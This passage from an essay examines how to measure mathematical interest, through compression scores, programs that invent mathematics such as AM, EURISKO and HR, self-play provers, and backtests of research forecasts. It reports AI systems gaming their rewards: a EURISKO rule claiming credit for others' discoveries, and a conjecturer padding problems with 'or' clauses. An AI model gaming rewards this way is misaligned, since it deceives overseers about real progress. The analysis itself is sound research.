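U = log₂ [P(a and b | h) / (P(a | h) × P(b | h))] − log₂ [P(a and b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

The bar means "given". Myrvold showed that if support is measured on the same logarithmic scale, the support a and b jointly give to h is the sum of the support from a, the support from b, and U. Unification is therefore a reason to believe a hypothesis as well as to like it.

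Newton's law of gravitation links the fall of a stone to the orbit of the Moon. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the earth's centre as the stone is, so its acceleration should be 60² = 3,600 times smaller. The stone accelerates at 9.8 metres per second squared, which gives 0.0027 for the Moon, matching its orbit. Suppose that each acceleration initially had 100 equally likely values and that the two were unrelated. If Newton's law holds, the stone's acceleration determines the Moon's, and U is log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. For the conjunction of Galileo's and Kepler's laws, U is zero, because it leaves the two accelerations unrelated.

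Marc Lange replied in 2004 that unifying facts in this sense is too easy, because a hypothesis can simply stipulate a link. The claim that the Moon's acceleration is 1/3,600 of the stone's, with no law behind it, also scores 6.6 bits. He argued that it is also too difficult, because a hypothesis that specifies both accelerations exactly makes both facts certain, so neither can add information about the other. Adding the stone's acceleration to Newton's law therefore reduces its score to zero.

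The measure has another problem in mathematics, because an ideal reasoner assigns every theorem probability 1, which makes every logarithm in the formula zero. Applying the measure to theorems would require the probabilities of a limited reasoner who has not yet found the proofs.

### How much a name saves

Compression is related to unification, and a computer can measure it. The measure is description length, the number of symbols needed to write down the assumptions and everything derived from them, rather than the number of assumptions. No algorithm can find the shortest description of every text, but a computer can easily calculate how much a particular definition or lemma shortens a particular text.

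Suppose that a library uses the same 40-line argument in ten places. Writing it out each time takes 400 lines. Stating it once as a lemma takes 40 lines plus, say, 3 for its name and statement, and each citation takes 2 more:

40 + 3 + 10 × 2 = 63

The lemma therefore saves 337 lines. If the library used the argument only once, the lemma would bring the total to 45 lines, 5 more than writing the argument out. Joining two unrelated lemmas into one also saves nothing, unless later proofs repeatedly use both.

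Each name also adds a choice at every step of a proof search, which this calculation leaves out. In a simple model from Barkeshli and colleagues, a program searching for a proof of D steps, with b choices at each step, must consider about b^D possibilities. With 10 choices and 12 steps, that is a trillion. A new lemma that halves the proof adds one choice and cuts the search to 11^6, or about 1.8 million. Adding 89 useless names to the library then raises the number of choices per step to 100 and brings the search back to a trillion. This may be why Kaliszyk and Urban's automated provers did worse with a million extra lemmas than with none.

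### Which statements to compress

Bengio and Whitammer (2024), in *Machine learning and information theory concepts towards an AI Mathematician*, propose that a program that invents conjectures should aim for a body of theorems that is short to write down but from which many provable statements follow in a few steps. A new theorem is useful if it improves this combination, so its value depends on what people have already proved. An ugly variant of a known theorem adds nothing if it is no shorter and no better at proving other results. In principle, a program with this objective could reject the dull variants that Gangloff's features did not detect.

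The proposal is an essay without experiments, and Bengio and Whitammer concede that the objective would take too much computation to calculate directly. They suggest looking at how, and how often, later proofs use a theorem, but simply counting uses would bring back the problems of Mathlib, where the most used item is a device for reading numerals. A more promising suggestion is to train a model on a body of theorems and test how accurately it guesses, before seeing any proof, which other statements in Mathlib are provable. Its guesses would supply the limited reasoner's probabilities that Myrvold's measure needs, and a laboratory could run the test today.

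If a library is judged by whether it makes "many provable statements" easy to derive, someone has to decide how much weight each kind of statement gets, and that decision again requires taste. Without weights, a library that made trivial statements easy to derive would score highest because there are so many of them. Barkeshli and colleagues point out how fast they multiply. Starting with ten propositions and joining every pair with "and" gives about 100 statements after one round, 10,000 after two and 100 million after three.

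Barkeshli and colleagues also define a theorem's efficiency as the length of its shortest proof, counting every statement in the proof, divided by the length of the theorem. A theorem with a short statement and a long proof is efficient because citing it avoids a lot of work. They offer this as one possible measure of importance and do not test it. They warn that these lengths depend on the formal system. For some pairs of systems that prove the same statements, no computable function limits how much longer a proof can become when translated from one to the other. A theorem's rank could therefore depend on the choice of system.

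### What Aksenov and colleagues measured in Mathlib

Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026), in *Compression is all you need*, go further and argue that compressibility distinguishes the mathematics people value from everything else that is provable. In their model, a proof is a string of basic symbols and a definition is a name for part of a string. Their main example is decimal notation. Writing 999 as tally marks takes 999 symbols, but with extra symbols for ten and a hundred it takes 27. Each further power of ten needs just one new name.

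This works because the order of tally marks does not matter. When order matters, the number of possible strings grows exponentially with their length. Aksenov and colleagues proved that, in that case, a set of names that grows only polynomially can shorten the hardest strings by at most a constant factor. Proofs might behave this way, since the order of their steps matters.

They compared these two cases with about 464,000 items from Mathlib as of October 2025. They measured each item's depth (the number of layers of definitions and theorems beneath it), its length as written, and its length after replacing every name with what it stands for until only basic symbols remained. The expanded length roughly doubled with each layer, while the written length stayed at around 50 to 120 tokens at every depth. The longest item expanded to about 10^104 symbols. Mathlib therefore looks more like decimal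 notation than like strings in which order matters.

However, Aksenov and colleagues did not compare Mathlib with a library of worthless theorems. Expanded length doubles with each layer in any library where a typical item cites two items from the layer below, so a program that piled trivial facts on top of one another could easily produce the same curve. The measurements show that Mathlib is deeply nested, but they do not show that nesting separates valuable mathematics from the rest. The researchers also found little compression when they counted only definitions, not theorems, as names, and this result is unexplained.

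They propose two scores for individual items. The first, which they nickname "taste", is the expanded length divided by the written length. Some very short items that they list suggest that this score would not work on its own:

| What the item states | Written length | Expanded length | "Taste" score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero is infinitesimal | 8 | 3.6 × 10^31 | 4.5 × 10^30 |
| A vector bundle's projection is an open map | 7 | 10^48 | 1.4 × 10^47 |
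| A smooth bump function is integrable | 9 | 2 × 10^54 | 2.2 × 10^53 |

The theorem that zero is infinitesimal is about as trivial as a theorem can be, but it scores highly because its few words refer to concepts built on many layers of other concepts. Anyone could get a similar score by stating an obvious fact about an advanced concept.

The second score, "interest", is the length of the proof divided by the length of the statement, both as written. Aksenov and colleagues explain how to make this score arbitrarily large. One example is the theorem that a certain formal system has no proof of 0 = 1 with fewer than k symbols. A few symbols can describe an enormous k, so the statement can be very short, but Pavel Pudlák showed that any proof of it within the system has length at least roughly √k. Few people would find the theorem interesting for each new value of k.

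The two scores can also conflict with the paper's main thesis. For example, computer scientists believe that when no assignment of true and false satisfies a random logical formula, proving this usually takes exponentially many steps, and that no definitions can shorten the proof much. Aksenov and colleagues place such theorems outside the mathematics that people value, but their "interest" score would rank them very highly.

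They suggest correcting for isolated curiosities with a version of PageRank that gives extra weight to high-scoring items and to whatever those items depend on. They acknowledge that nobody has yet compared their measures systematically with human judgments. Gangloff's results provide part of that comparison. The ratio of proof length to statement length helped predict which theorems people singled out, but clearly less well than all the ex-ante features together, so it is far from a definition of interest.

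### Scoring results by their connections

In *Connected Theorems*, Bérczi, Dong and colleagues (2025) score results by their position in a network. They collected 102,185 papers from 180 journals and had a language model extract about 1.9 million theorems and the earlier theorems that each proof uses. They then linked these to conjectures, authors and fields, and ran an algorithm similar to PageRank on the whole network.

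In the version used to rank fields over time, 80% of the weight in a theorem's score comes from the theorems that cite it. Another 10% comes from its paper, 5% from whether a talk at the International Congress of Mathematicians cited it, and 5% from any conjecture it tries to resolve. A paper's score in turn depends partly on its authors, its journal and citations in talks at the congress. These inputs make the scores hard to validate, because any agreement with expert opinion would partly reflect the expert opinion that went into them.

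Bérczi and colleagues mainly report results for whole fields. For instance, they find that real, complex and harmonic analysis influences differential equations and dynamical systems 51% more than the reverse. They have not tested how much the field rankings depend on the chosen weights, and they report no comparison with experts' rankings of theorems. Their method also gives a theorem no direct credit for linking distant fields, so a technical lemma cited by a hundred papers in one specialty can outrank a result that joins two specialties.

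The formula reduces the weight of a citation to 0.05 if both theorems are in the same paper, and to 0.1 if the papers share an author. But it then rescales each theorem's outgoing weights so that they add up to one. If a theorem cites one result from its own paper and one by other people, the result from its own paper gets 0.05/1.05, or about 5%, of the weight the theorem passes on. If the theorem cites only the result from its own paper, that result gets 100%. Authors could therefore avoid the penalty entirely by adding theorems that cite only their own results.

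### Cheap ways to appear unifying

One trick is to bundle unrelated things into a single definition. Someone could define a "trio" as a prime number, a knot and a differential equation, replacing three definitions with one. Measuring length instead of the number of definitions removes most of the benefit, since the bundle takes at least as long to write as its parts. The "taste" score is still vulnerable, because a bundle of three advanced concepts takes only a few words to write, but its expanded length includes that of all three. Testing on a fixed set of human-written proofs prevents this, because those proofs rarely need all three concepts at once, so the bundle does not shorten them.

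The same test also stops a program from padding its own library. A program could write out the 40-line argument a hundred times, 4,000 lines in all, then introduce the lemma and count a saving of 3,757 lines. Programs rewarded for compression progress, discussed in the next section, have an obvious incentive to do this. Repetition gains a program nothing if the proofs to be shortened come from people and the program cannot add to them.

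Even with a fixed set of proofs, people can choose a formal language that favours their idea. If the language has the 40-line argument built in as a command, ten uses take 20 lines, and the argument itself seems to add nothing. Lean already has such commands, called tactics, and Aksenov and colleagues count a call to one as a single token however many steps it performs. In theory, switching languages changes the shortest description of anything by at most the length of a translator between the two, but a translator might take thousands of lines, and the lemma in the example saved only 337. The testers therefore have to fix the language in advance as well, and count the length of every command that somebody adds to it.

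Superficial links between fields are a subtler problem, because a score that counts connected fields would reward them. For example, networks, family trees and rankings are all sets with a relation between their members, so a definition of "set with a relation" connects many subjects without necessarily helping with any of them. Measuring how far apart the fields are may not help much, since Gangloff found that the distance between the subfields a theorem draws on adds nothing to predictions beyond their number. A better test is whether a concept shortens a fixed set of proofs from several fields, because a link that transfers no argument between fields won't shorten them. The concept of a group passes, since a single proof that inverses are unique replaces separate proofs for numbers, matrices and symmetries.

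A program that has seen the test proofs could still do well by naming long passages that happen to recur in them. Testers can prevent this by letting it choose its definitions from one half of the proofs and measuring how much they shorten the other half.

Even an accurate compression score would miss some fruitful work. Furstenberg proved Szemerédi's theorem after Szemerédi had already proved it. Adding Furstenberg's proof to a library that contained the first proof would make the library longer, so Furstenberg's proof would score below zero, even though its method led to new theorems.

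## Measures of interest in programs that invent mathematics

A compression score that resists padding needs a fixed set of human proofs to shorten. A program that invents its own concepts may have no such set, but it still has to choose what to work on next, because it could define far more concepts than it can examine. Programmers have usually had the program compute a measure of interest from its own records. This scores every idea instantly, but it is much less clear that the score tracks fruitfulness, and a program that computes its own score may find many ways to raise it.

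### AM and EURISKO

Douglas Lenat completed AM, the Automated Mathematician, at Stanford University in 1976. It began with 115 concepts, mostly from elementary set theory, and 243 hand-written rules. Some rules made new concepts from old ones, and others rated how interesting a concept was. According to Gangloff, the ratings depended on things like how many examples a concept had and whether it was linked to concepts already rated highly. AM kept a list of possible tasks and always carried out the highest-rated one.

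This is how AM arrived at prime numbers. Once it had defined the divisors of a number, it followed a rule to examine extreme cases and collected the numbers with very few divisors. It found that those with exactly three, such as 4, 9 and 25, were all squares whose square roots had exactly two divisors. This unexpected link raised the rating of numbers with two divisors, which are the primes. AM later conjectured that every number has a unique factorisation into primes, though it could not prove anything.

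In 1984 Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna argued that Lenat's published account did not match the program, and that some rules were too vague for a reader to tell what they did. Lenat's own interests could also affect the ratings, because one rule raised the priority of any task involving a concept the user had recently mentioned, and Lenat was usually the user.

In their own reassessment, published the same year, Lenat and John Seely Brown attributed much of AM's success to Lisp, the programming language in which it stored its concepts. A Lisp test for whether two lists are equal compares their first elements and then does the same with the rest. If AM deleted the comparison of elements, the remaining code tested whether the lists had the same length, which is close to the concept of number. In a language where such a deletion produced nonsense, AM would have found much less with the same rules.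 If Lenat and Brown were right, some of AM's apparent taste came from Lisp, and AM needed its ratings only to choose among options that were already unusually good.

A rating based on links favours concepts related to those the program already rates highly. Numbers with a prime number of divisors would gain a higher rating from their link to the primes, while a concept with no links to the existing favourites would start near the bottom, even if it later led to a new area of mathematics.

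In EURISKO, AM's successor, the rules were themselves concepts with a numerical worth, so the program could invent, change and rate its own rules. A rule gained worth when it helped to discover something valuable. One of the first rules that EURISKO invented soon had nearly the maximum worth. Lenat found that whenever another rule produced a valuable conjecture, this one added its own name to the list of discoverers.

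Lenat found this kind of gaming hard to prevent, because the rules could rewrite EURISKO's code, including any safeguard against them. He eventually put a small part of the code where no rule could change it. Another invented rule recommended deleting every machine-invented rule, but it was one of the first that EURISKO deleted.

EURISKO's best-known success was outside mathematics. In 1981 Lenat used it to design a fleet that won a national tournament of a space-war game. Simulated battles provided a score that rules could not raise by adding their names to discoveries. Lenat still gave himself about 60% of the credit, because he had looked through the results each morning and discarded the bad ones.

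### Graffiti and HR

Siemion Fajtlowicz's program Graffiti, from the 1980s, made conjectures about graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. It looked for inequalities that held for every graph in its collection. Thousands of dull inequalities pass that test, so Fajtlowicz also required a new inequality to give a sharper bound, for at least one stored graph, than all those the program had already kept.

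Suppose the inequalities kept so far show that some quantity is at least 2, 3 and 5 for three stored graphs. The program would keep a new formula that gives 1, 4 and 2, because it improves the bound for the second graph. The program would reject a formula that gives 2, 3 and 4, because it improves none of the bounds.

One of Graffiti's conjectures was that the average distance between two points in a connected graph is never more than the size of the largest set of points with no lines between them. Fan Chung proved this in 1988. Other graph theorists, including Erdős, also worked on Graffiti's conjectures, and their work is better evidence of interest than any score the program could compute for its own conjectures. But Fajtlowicz chose which conjectures to circulate, so the credit is again shared. The condition itself would keep an ugly formula whose constants happen to suit one stored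 graph, and reject a simple, memorable bound if messier ones already matched it on every graph.

In the late 1990s Simon Colton, Alan Bundy and Toby Walsh developed HR, a program named after Hardy and Ramanujan. It combined old concepts into new ones and scored them on several measures. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) reimplemented five of these measures. The table uses that paper's definitions, except for novelty, which follows the original intention in HR. The examples are new.

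| Measure | What raises it | Dull concept with a high score | Valuable concept with a low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicability | A large share of the stored cases are examples | Numbers equal to themselves (100%) | Perfect numbers (2% of the numbers up to 100) |
| Parsimony | Few inputs and outputs | Being equal to 7 | The greatest common divisor of two numbers |
| Comprehensibility | Few construction steps | Multiples of 1 | Prime numbers |
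| Productivity | Many later concepts use it | Equality | Any concept that is a minute old |
| Novelty | Few other concepts have the same examples | Numbers whose digits add up to 11 | The algebraists' definition of a prime |

The last entry is the definition that Tappenden discussed. It picks out the same primes among whole numbers as the schoolroom definition, so a program that compares lists of examples would treat it as a duplicate. The formula that Tsoukalas and colleagues print for novelty rises with the number of duplicates. If their program used it as printed, it rewarded repetition, which would help explain why it did no better than random choice. Productivity has a different flaw, because if the program builds more often on productive concepts, a concept with an early lead will extend it whatever its merits.

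HR's best-known invention is the refactorable number, which is divisible by the number of its divisors. For example, 12 has six divisors and is divisible by 6. HR also conjectured that every odd refactorable number is a square. The proof is short. An odd number has only odd divisors, so an odd refactorable number must have an odd number of divisors, and only squares do. Colton published the concept in 1999, then learned that two mathematicians had defined the same numbers in 1990. So HR could produce a concept that people independently thought worth defining, although little other mathematics uses it.

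### Learning the measure instead of writing it

Tsoukalas and colleagues tried to learn a measure of interest. They built FERMAT, an environment in which a program develops a theory step by step. The program can make definitions in nine ways, make conjectures in four, and call an automated prover. For instance, it can start from "x times z equals y" and define "x divides y" to mean that such a z exists.

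The test counted how many items from a fixed list the program rediscovered in 60 seconds. The list for number theory had 180 concepts, conjectures and theorems from an introductory textbook. The list for a finite field, in this case a system of arithmetic with only 27 elements, had 67 items.

Their method, EvoAbstract, has a language model, GPT-4o-mini, write short Python functions that rate concepts. Each function guides some runs in FERMAT, and the model then writes variations on the most successful ones. Every eight rounds, it also extracts useful pieces of code for later functions to reuse. The table gives the average number of items found from three starting points:

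| Measure of interest | Zero, successor and equality | Basic arithmetic | Finite field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 4.68 | 4.44 | 2.33 |
| Comprehensibility, the best hand-written measure | 8.23 | 8.55 | 5.38 |
| Hand-written measures, equally weighted | 6.57 | 5.93 | 3.93 |
| Evolved functions, without extracted code | 10.23 | 22.41 | 11.34 |
| EvoAbstract | 9.62 | 23.98 | 9.82 |

EvoAbstract found 2.8 times as many items as the best hand-written measure when starting from basic arithmetic, but only 17% more when starting from almost nothing, a difference well within the variation between runs. Extracting code helped in only one of the three settings, and the results there varied enough that the difference could be chance. In number theory, random choice found more than half as many items as the comprehensibility measure. FERMAT's ways of making definitions are therefore responsible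 for some of the results, as Lenat and Brown thought Lisp was for AM's.

The best average is only 13% of the textbook list. Tsoukalas and colleagues used the same list to select the functions and to report the results, so the list was a training signal. Testing the functions on a different branch of mathematics would show whether they capture anything general about interest. A list of known items also gives no credit for a valuable concept that the textbook omits. The evolved functions rated equality too highly, which filled the theories with redundant or empty statements.

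### A long proof behind a short statement

Patel, Rammal and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to discover interesting mathematics*, reward theorems whose proofs are long compared with their statements. Gangloff reports that they checked this ratio against how much a theorem helps compress a library, and that they acknowledge it ignores how far apart the fields a theorem connects are.

The ratio helps predict which theorems mathematicians single out, but Gangloff points out that a routine computation can also have a long proof and a short statement. For example, a proof that the 10,000th prime is 104,729 has to account for all the smaller primes if it spells out every step, so the ratio is enormous, but the fact leads to no further mathematics. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes takes a few lines. The product of the primes in any finite list, plus one, has a prime factor that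 is not in the list. The ratio is tiny, yet mathematicians have adapted the argument for over two thousand years.

The ratio also depends on the prover. If a program misses a short proof and finds a long one, an easy theorem will look deep. Once someone adds a command that checks primes automatically, the proof about 104,729 shrinks to one line and the theorem's score drops sharply. Rewarding a program for a high ratio therefore gives it a reason not to look for shorter proofs.

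### Conjectures that are barely provable

Another approach rewards conjectures that the program can only just prove. *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024) describes Minimo, a system that starts with only the axioms of a subject and an untrained language model. The model proposes 200 conjectures, searches for proofs, and trains on what it finds. Of the statements it proves, the system counts as hard the 10% whose proofs the model had assigned the lowest probability in advance, and the model learns to propose more like them.

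At first, Minimo could prove only 10% to 20% of its conjectures, so it also learns from whatever it proves during a failed search. For instance, while trying to prove that 2 + 1 = 0, it may prove that 2 + 1 = 3, which becomes a training example. Without these extra examples, it soon proposed only easy conjectures.

Over five rounds, Minimo's proofs in group theory grew from an average of 2.67 steps to 5. By the last round, the conjecture with the longest proof, nine steps, said that for every element g of a group with identity e,

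if e = (g⁻¹)², then e² = e(e(e((g⁻¹)²)))

Multiplying by e changes nothing, so this means only that e = e whenever (g⁻¹)² = e. Poesia and colleagues explain that Minimo cannot add lemmas or definitions to its library, so its easiest way to make a conjecture harder is to lengthen it.

But the dull conjectures were useful exercises. Minimo became better at proving 35 theorems from a logic textbook and ten from a game that teaches formal proof, none of which it had trained on. The reward may work for teaching a prover and still be a poor measure of taste, because a good exercise stretches the prover's current ability, while a fruitful theorem is useful to other people. The reward is zero for theorems that the prover finds easy, such as the commutative law of addition after enough training. It is also zero for conjectures that the prover cannot prove yet, which include most of the open problems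 that have shaped mathematics.

*STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025) applies the same idea to a language model that has already learned from human mathematics. The model acts as both conjecturer and prover, and as conjecturer it aims for statements that are barely provable. *LeanConjecturer* (2025) reports that STP's conjectures tended to concentrate on a few topics even when STP started from varied theorems.

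### Compression progress

Jürgen Schmidhuber has proposed a general theory that covers not only mathematics but also art, music and jokes, most fully in *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008). An observation is interesting to a learner if it helps the learner to describe everything it has seen in fewer bits. The reward is the improvement:

compression progress = description length before learning − description length after learning

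One measure of interest rewards a learner for the bits it saves by finding a pattern in data. A thousand digits of π take about 3,300 bits to store one by one, so a learner that discovers a 600-bit program for computing them saves 2,700 bits. A thousand zeros earn no reward if the learner already knows the pattern, and a thousand random digits earn none because there is no pattern to find. If the reward were for failed predictions instead, a program would watch the static on a broken television forever, because it could never learn to predict it.

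A learner that cracks an arbitrary code can then compress a million words of encoded shopping lists, which is a great deal of compression progress that nobody else would value. Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes does almost nothing to shorten a list of the first million, because it gives no information about which numbers are on the list. Compression progress also depends on what the learner already knows. A program rewarded for it will gain little from group theory once it has learned the subject, however much new work groups still make possible. A program that produces its own data can also earn the reward by padding its library.

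Compression progress is also known only after the learner has done the work, which is too late for choosing what to work on. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, ask whether past progress predicts future progress. They consider an ideal learner that tries increasingly complicated models of some data. Let m be the complexity in bits of the model that last produced a saving, and t the complexity it has now reached. Under two of the three assumptions they consider about where data come from, the chance of any further saving is roughly

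2^(−(t − m))

The chance is 1 in 8 if the last saving was three bits ago, and about 1 in 1,000 if it was ten bits ago. The size and number of earlier savings hardly matter. Under the third assumption, which favours data that a computer can produce quickly, the chance is always close to zero.

The formula is approximate because it leaves out a factor that can grow with the length of the data. For a string of 1,000 bits, that factor could be large enough to cancel a ten-bit gap. The theory also measures effort on a scale that no computer can calculate. Herrmann and Schmidhuber report that experiments on three simple computing systems confirmed the trends, but none of them involved mathematics.

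If the rule carried over to research, it would favour subjects with a recent breakthrough. A program following it would have dropped quaternions well before programmers found a use for them in 1985. Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that a program should also take into account what the data are about, which they treat as choosing a different starting assumption for each kind of data. But a program would have to learn the right assumption for mathematics from somewhere, and the obvious source is the mathematics people have chosen to keep.

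### How far such programs drift

The best evidence on drift comes from *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026), which trained a conjecturer and a solver for 200 rounds, compared with Minimo's five. The solver had 3,323 target problems. For each one the solver had not solved, the conjecturer wrote an easier, related problem, which the solver attempted eight times. The conjecturer received no reward if all eight attempts failed or if the problem was among the easiest 30%. Otherwise, its reward was the share of attempts that failed.

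Under this reward alone, the conjecturer learned to write long conclusions joined by "or". By late in training, more than 80% of its problems had this form. This may be because such problems can earn a high reward with almost no mathematical content. Suppose a conclusion joins one easy fact to seven confusing falsehoods. Proving the easy fact proves the whole conclusion, but a solver that picks one of the eight parts at random will succeed only about once in eight attempts. The reward is then 7/8, the highest possible.

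Bailey and colleagues prevented this by multiplying the reward by a score from an LLM judge that assessed whether each problem was relevant to its target and cleanly stated. The share of "or" problems then stayed close to its level in the target problems. By the end of training, the 7-billion-parameter solver had solved more of the targets than a 671-billion-parameter model did in four attempts at each.

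A program can drift away from what helps it learn as well as from what people value. Drifting away from human taste alone may not be a failure. Herrmann and Schmidhuber point out that what helps a person to learn may not help a machine, and Minimo improved by practising on statements that no mathematician would want. But in the longer experiment, the artificial problems also stopped helping the solver with its targets, and five rounds may be too few to reveal this.

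Fixes to these measures have usually reintroduced human judgment. Bailey and colleagues wrote their judge's instructions after a long trial run in which they read the generated problems and noted their flaws. Chen and Li (2026) report in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* that Dong and Ma filtered out inelegant conjectures.

Chen and Li propose a measure that does not rely on human judgments of elegance. They treat theorems as points in a network and link two if every prover of a given kind would have about the same chance of proving each. They show that, under certain assumptions, the number of theorems a program can prove grows exponentially with the number of training rounds. Because these theorems could all be increasingly hard arithmetic problems, Chen and Li also count the theorems within a few links of something the program can prove. This count favours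 knowledge spread across many parts of the network. It would penalise a program that proves only arithmetic, but it would also give little credit for a deep theory of one subject and would not penalise a program that learns a single trivial theorem in every part of mathematics.

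## Forecasts checked against later research

A program that computes interest from its own records can raise its score by changing the records. In a backtest, other people's later papers determine the score. The forecaster sees only work up to a past date, and the testers compare its ideas with what researchers published afterwards. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a cutoff date long enough ago for later work to have appeared.
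2. Let the forecaster read only papers from before that date.
3. Collect its ideas and allow no changes after that.
4. Look for later papers that match each idea.
5. Weight each match by the later paper's impact, for instance its citations.

Testers don't have to wait for results because the later papers already exist, but a language model may have been trained on them.

### HindSight and its cutoff

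Jiang (2026), in *HINDSIGHT*, set the cutoff at June 2023 and had Llama-3.3-70B, an open language model, write 200 ideas on ten topics in AI. For half the ideas, the model started from an existing paper and could look up others from before the cutoff. For the rest, it received only the topic's name. The later research consisted of 27,589 papers published through December 2025.

To match ideas to papers, a second model turned each text into a list of 768 numbers, so that texts on similar subjects got similar lists. For each idea, Jiang took the 20 most similar papers and kept those with a similarity of at least 0.96, where 1 means identical lists. Each of these papers has an impact of

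0.6 × citations + 0.4 × venue

The citation score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most cited paper in the pool. The venue score is 1 for papers at seven leading conferences and 0 for all others. An idea's score is the highest impact among its matches, or 0 if it has none.

Of the ideas written with lookup, 81% matched a paper, and their average score was 0.297. Without lookup, 42% matched and the average was 0.119. An LLM judge scored the two groups almost the same on overall quality (7.44 against 7.40 out of 10), and it rated the ideas written without lookup as more novel and more likely to have an impact.

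Ideas written with lookup scored 2.5 times as high as those written without it, mostly because they were 1.9 times as likely to match a paper. Among ideas that matched, those written with lookup scored only 1.3 times as high. Citations also mattered less than expected from the formula. An idea gets 0.4 for resembling one paper at a leading conference, and the median idea with lookup scored 0.403, so citations probably added only 0.003. The gap also depends on the similarity threshold. The ratio of scores was 1.1 at a threshold of 0.93, where nearly every idea matched a paper, and 3.8 at 0.965.

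Jiang concludes that LLM judges overrate novel-sounding ideas that never materialise. For example, the judge gave 8 out of 10 to a game-theoretic framework for AI alignment that matched no paper, and 7.33 to a specific proposal for image generation that matched a paper with 53 citations. Among the ideas written with lookup, the judge's novelty ratings correlated at −0.29 with HindSight scores.

This is weak evidence for the conclusion. An idea unlike anything published will match few papers however good it is, so novel ideas would get lower HindSight scores even if the judge recognised novelty perfectly. The judge's impact ratings are a fairer test, and they also correlated negatively with the HindSight scores (−0.225). But neither correlation was distinguishable from zero among the ideas written without lookup, and all the ratings came from one model.

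The cutoff is a more serious problem. The forecasts are supposed to date from June 2023, but Llama's training data run to December 2023, so they could include papers from the first six months of the period being forecast. Jiang describes those six months as a safety margin against leakage, but the training data would have to end before the cutoff to rule out leakage. Jiang's example of a success is an idea for controlling image generators that matched IP-Adapter, a paper with 1,397 citations that appeared in August 2023, within those six months.

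The same model generated both sets of ideas, so leakage alone wouldn't explain why lookup helped. But a paper from early 2023 might have prompted the model to recall follow-up papers from its training data, without improving its ability to predict new research. Jiang could fix this by counting only matches from January 2024 onwards, which would still leave two years of papers.

### IdeaForecastBench and the advantage of being vague

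*Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger backtest called IdeaForecastBench. It combined 52 machine learning topics with 12 monthly cutoffs from July 2024 to June 2025, for a total of 624 rounds. In each round, a model proposed five ideas and was scored against papers on the topic from roughly the next four months.

For each idea, an LLM judge read the ten most similar papers and gave each three ratings from 0 to 3, for how well it agreed with the idea on the problem, the method and the specifics. A match needs at least 5 points for problem and method combined and at least 2 for specifics. Each paper can count as a match for only one idea, and its impact does not affect whether it matches.

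| Model | Rounds with a match, using recent abstracts | Rounds with a match, using a summary | Ideas matched, using a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 48.7% | 75.6% | 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.1% | 94.9% | 52.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 61.5% | 95.4% | 55.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 22.6% | 53.2% | 17.2% |

All four models did better when they first condensed up to 60 recent papers into one paragraph than when they read up to 20 abstracts directly. But a model with 7 billion parameters beat GPT-4.1 suspiciously easily. Li and colleagues had a language model rate a sample of forecasts for breadth, from 0 to 12, without showing it any later papers. Forecasts made from summaries averaged 3.6 for GPT-4.1 and about 6.5 for the two Qwen2.5 models. The broadest forecasts in the sample matched 41% of the time and the narrowest 21%.

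Qwen2.5-7B's lead over GPT-4.1 shrank only from 19 points to 16 when a match required full marks for specifics. But Li and colleagues point out that this rating measures how closely a paper fits the forecast, and a paper can fit a broad forecast very closely, so they can't tell how much of the lead comes from breadth. People also disagree about what counts as a match. In an earlier exercise, agreement among eight annotators was 0.135 on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

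Leakage seems less of a problem here than in HindSight. GPT-4.1's training data end around the start of June 2024, before the first cutoff. Qwen3.5-9B is the newest of the four models and so the most likely to have been trained on the later papers, but it scored lowest.

Li and colleagues also used a backtest as a training signal, rewarding a version of Qwen2.5-7B for anticipating later papers. The trained model found a match in only 54.5% of rounds, far fewer than the untrained model did when given a summary. But the forecasts that reached the judge described their methods in a median of four words, perhaps because software had dropped the rest, so the result is weak evidence about whether such training can work.

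### Questions about distant planets

In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, Mao (2026) backtested ten research questions about the atmospheres of planets outside the solar system, with a cutoff at the end of 2020. The questions came from a system that looks for tensions between published claims. A language model compared each question with the most similar papers from 2021 to 2026, and people reviewed its verdicts. Later work had answered two of the questions, partly addressed seven, and independently posed the tenth without resolving it.

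The pilot's best result came from a question about the planet HD 209458 b, where an influential 2017 paper had reported surprisingly little water. The question was whether the shortage was real or an artefact of the analysis, and three later analyses found that it was an artefact. However, the system's original question had assumed the shortage was real. People who knew the literature from after 2020 reworded it before the test, so the result can't be treated as a forecast made without hindsight. Mao acknowledges this risk and published the edits.

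Mao then ran larger tests at the same cutoff, in which a language model assigned the labels without human review:

| Source of the questions | Number | Addressed at all | Answered | Premise refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random papers, fixed template | 125 | 73% | 11% | 0% |
| Highly cited papers, fixed template | 125 | 87% | 26% | 3% |
| Open questions stated in reviews | 49 | 92% | 22% | 0% |
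| GPT-4.1 alone | 125 | 96% | 15% | 0% |
| Conflicting papers, fixed template | 125 | 77% | 25% | 2% |
| Conflicting papers, worded by GPT-4.1 | 125 | 74% | 39% | 13% |

Researchers almost always did work related to GPT-4.1's questions, but they answered them about as often as questions about random papers. Only 5% of GPT-4.1's questions named a specific planet or other object. The questions in the last two rows were based on pairs of abstracts, found by a simple program, that disagreed about whether a substance was present in the same object. The template version wrote its questions without a language model, so they could not have drawn on a model's memory of later papers. Its lead over GPT-4.1 in answered questions could still be due to chance.

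When GPT-4.1 worded the questions about the same kind of conflict, later work answered 39% of them. Some of that improvement may come from the judging, because it is easier to declare a sharp either/or question answered.

To check for leakage, Mao repeated the test with cutoffs in 2010, 2015, 2020 and 2024. GPT-4.1 could not have read the papers used to score the 2024 questions. Later work answered 16% of those questions, compared with 15% across the three earlier cutoffs. These results give no sign that GPT-4.1 was relying on remembered answers, though with only 50 questions per cutoff, Mao could have missed a moderate effect.

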